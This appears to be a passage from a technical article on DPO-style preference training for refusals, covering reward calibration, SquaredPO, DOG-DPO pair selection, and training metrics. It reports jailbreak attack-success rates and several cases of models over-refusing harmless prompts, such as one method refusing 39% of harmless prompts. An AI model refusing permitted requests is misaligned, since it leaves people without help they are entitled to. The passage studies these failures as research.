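None of these tests measured refusals, and the benefit may not extend to them. The method helps the chosen answer only when the dot product of the score vectors is positive, as it was for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. A refusal and a harmful answer share few words, so their dot product may be small or negative more often. The method seems better suited to pairs of two refusals.

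### Reward calibration

No single value of $f$ suits every pair or every stage of training, so Chen and colleagues adjust the ratio of the weights, $d_+/d_-$, during training to keep it in the middle range from the section on gradients. For a positive cosine $\rho$, that range is $\rho k \le d_+/d_- \le k/\rho$, where $k$ is again the length of the rejected answer's score vector divided by the length of the chosen answer's.

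Reward calibration aims for a ratio of $k$, the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. It can be added to any loss that has these two weights:

1. Compute the log-probabilities of both answers and the weights $d_+$ and $d_-$ that the loss assigns.
2. Estimate the lengths of the score vectors from the output layer alone, or from the last trainable adapter layers if most of the network is frozen.
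3. Smooth the weights and lengths with running averages of their logarithms, then calculate $a = \sqrt{k\,d_-/d_+}$, with limits that keep the ratio inside the range.
4. Multiply the chosen answer's gradient by $a$ and the rejected answer's by $1/a$, then update the model as usual.

To do this without changing the value of the loss, the code replaces the log-probabilities with

$$\tilde z_+ = a z_+ + (1-a)\,\text{sg}(z_+), \qquad \tilde z_- = \tfrac{1}{a} z_- + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{a}\big)\,\text{sg}(z_-)$$

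where $\text{sg}$ keeps a number's value but blocks its gradient. In the example, $k$ is 2.5 and DPO's ratio is 1, so $a$ is 1.58. One step then raises the refusal by 3.2 and lowers the harmful answer by 7.9, in units of the step size times DPO's original weight. The margin grows by 11.1 instead of 19.

Chen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested general knowledge and reasoning. Calibration raised DPO's average score from 26.9 to 28.8 on Pythia-2.8B, from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B gain exaggerates the benefit. That model scored 36.1 before DPO and 36.8 after two epochs of ordinary DPO, so the 24.3 looks like the result of one failed run. On average, calibration added about 22 minutes to an 11-hour training run. They also trained on HH-RLHF, which includes harmful requests, but again measured general ability and not refusals.

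Calibration could keep training a stock refusal that the model has already learned. Once the model gives a refusal readily, the refusal's score vector becomes short, so $k$ grows and calibration puts more weight on the refusal. If the refusal's score vector shrinks to length 0.1 while the harmful answer's stays at 5, calibration pushes on the refusal about seven times as strongly as DPO does. This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured it.

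### Losses built on nonconvex f-divergences

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the function $f(t)$ in DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model (unrelated to the fraction $f$ above). With $t_+$ and $t_-$ as the two answers' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_+) - \beta f'(t_-)\big)$$

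The paper calls a loss displacement-resistant if $f$ reaches its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. DPO's $f$ reaches its minimum at about 0.37. A separate condition, that $f'(t)$ goes to negative infinity as $t$ approaches zero, makes the derivation of the loss valid. The paper proves that a loss must be displacement-resistant to prevent displacement, but not that this is sufficient.

The proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, so $f'(t) = (\log t)/t$. Differentiating gives the two weights:

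$$d_\pm = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[z_+e^{-z_+} - z_-e^{-z_-}]\big)\,(1-z_\pm)\,e^{-z_\pm}$$

These weights do not always favour the refusal. At the start they are equal, as in DPO. If the refusal has lost 1 unit of log-probability and the harmful answer 2, the rejected weight is about four times the chosen one. By the first-order equations, this makes the refusal more likely to decline further. The paper attributes the protection to a penalty that strengthens as an answer loses probability, but the formula suggests that early saturation also matters. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in the experiments, the shared factor is practically zero once the harmful answer has lost 6 units and the refusal none, while DPO's factor is still 0.485.

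Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for four epochs on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.2% kept falling in every later epoch under SquaredPO, compared with nearly all under DPO. The table gives win rates against the model before training.

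| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that longer DPO training did, but it hardly improved on the starting model. The experiments did not include refusals.

In SquaredPO's formula, the weight on the chosen answer reaches zero when that answer is about 2.7 times as probable as at the start, a gain of 1 unit of log-probability, and becomes negative beyond that. The refusals in Razin and colleagues' gold pairs gained far more. SquaredPO may therefore be suitable for preserving refusals that a model already gives, but it is doubtful whether it could teach them to a model that usually complies.

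### Choosing the pairs

Selecting training pairs changes which score vectors the trainer adds up, but not the weights. CHES filtering scores each pair separately. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) also considers whether a pair repeats what the model learns from other pairs.

The method represents each pair by the average internal state for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. It extracts the main directions of variation in these differences for the largest dataset, then adds directions from each other dataset that the largest one misses. A greedy procedure then picks pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions. Two similarly worded refusals would probably have a small difference, so the method should tend to leave such pairs out, although it was not designed to prevent displacement.

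The experiments used 30,000 pairs (11.6%) selected from the 259,000 in five safety datasets. Robustness in the table is 1 minus the average attack success rate on four benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.616 |
| Random 30,000 | 0.811 | 0.692 |
| DOG-DPO's 30,000 | 0.966 | 0.773 |
| All 259,000 | 0.977 | 0.744 |

Variety among the selected pairs clearly mattered, because attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% to 25.5% when Zhang and colleagues selected pairs only by the size of the difference. Selection had less room to help on Llama-3.1-8B, where 30,000 random pairs already cut attack success from 51.0% to 7.0% and DOG-DPO's selection cut it to 3.5%.

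These results measure resistance to harmful requests, but we can't tell from attack success whether the probability of the chosen refusals fell. The evidence on harmless requests is more limited. SDPO, a competing selection method, stopped every attack on three benchmarks but refused 39% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The paper states that DOG-DPO avoids this failure, but it gives no comparable figure.

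### Protecting a sentence that fits every request

A change that protects a refusal on harmful prompts may also make it more likely on harmless ones, because a sentence like "I can't help with that" can answer many different prompts. Raising the probability of a good bread recipe does little harm on other prompts, since the recipe wouldn't answer a question about tax.

With separate weights, a step on a harmful prompt $x$ changes the refusal margin on a harmless prompt $x'$ by

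$$\eta\,\big[d_+\,\delta(x')\cdot s_R(x) - d_-\,\delta(x')\cdot s_C(x)\big]$$

In the one-word case from the section on harmless requests, before the model has learned to refuse, raising the refusal contributes 1.5 per unit of weight and lowering compliance contributes 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the total is 0.10 for DPO, 0.095 for DPO-Shift at $f = 0.8$, and 1.60 for DPO with a supervised term at $\alpha = 1$.

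The same step also teaches the model to refuse the harmful prompt 16 times as fast, so the supervised term doesn't necessarily cause 16 times as much over-refusal. In this simple case, over-refusal and refusal of the harmful prompt stay in proportion whatever the weights, but with whole answers the proportion can change. Stock refusals push the parameters in much the same direction for every prompt, while harmful answers vary, so extra weight on the refusal probably affects other prompts more than the same weight on the harmful answer. If so, lowering the rejected weight would carry less risk of over-refusal than raising the chosen weight.

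That conclusion is an inference, since most of the measurements come from supervised training. When Chen, Hao and colleagues halved the weight of harmful examples in SFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered more harmless prompts but became less safe. ORPO models refused fewer harmless prompts than ordinary SFT models, but the training data differed. Razin and colleagues did not measure helpfulness after adding their supervised term.

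A trainer can reduce the risk by applying the supervised term to helpful answers as well. Xue and colleagues write this balance for SFT as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} -\log \pi_\theta(y_R \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} -\log \pi_\theta(y_C \mid x)$$

where $y_R$ is a refusal, $y_C$ is a helpful answer, and $\alpha$ now sets the balance between them. The refusals may not need much weight. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, earlier work found that making refusals about 5% of the SFT data is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. DCR and GOAL, which reduce the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts, could be combined with any of these losses, but that combination also needs testing.

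### What to record during training

Besides the loss and the margin, someone training refusals should record:

- **The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, separately.** These should cover held-out pairs as well as training pairs, with per-token averages so that long answers don't dominate.
- **The total probability of refusing.** The trainer can estimate it from several sampled answers to each prompt.
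- **Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts.** The harmless set should include prompts that look dangerous, and the judge should report harmful answers separately from failures to refuse.

Measured refusal rates depend on how repeated samples are counted. If a model refuses each prompt with probability 0.8, its average refusal rate is 80%, but its strict rate, the share of prompts for which all ten samples are refusals, is only 11%. In *MCP Safety Training*, the average refusal rate after DPO was 3.8 times the strict rate. The average estimates the total probability of refusing, while the strict rate is closer to the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly.

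Refusal rates on harmful prompts can also hide a serious increase in refusals of harmless ones. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO made a model safer but reduced its accuracy on an over-refusal test from 91.8% to 80.7%. When the pairs were selected in a more standard way, safety reached 100% but accuracy on the over-refusal test fell to 51.8%.

Recorded together, these quantities help to separate the effects:

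| Chosen refusal's log-probability | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Same or more | Same | Probability moved to other refusals |
| Falls | Fewer | Same or fewer | Probability moved to harmful answers |
| Rises | Same | Same | The refusal is still too improbable to appear, or the model already refused |
| Rises | More | More | Refusing spread to harmless requests |

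The trainer should take these measurements at several checkpoints, because a test at the end of training would miss a brief shift like the rise of "Yes" in the one-word experiments.
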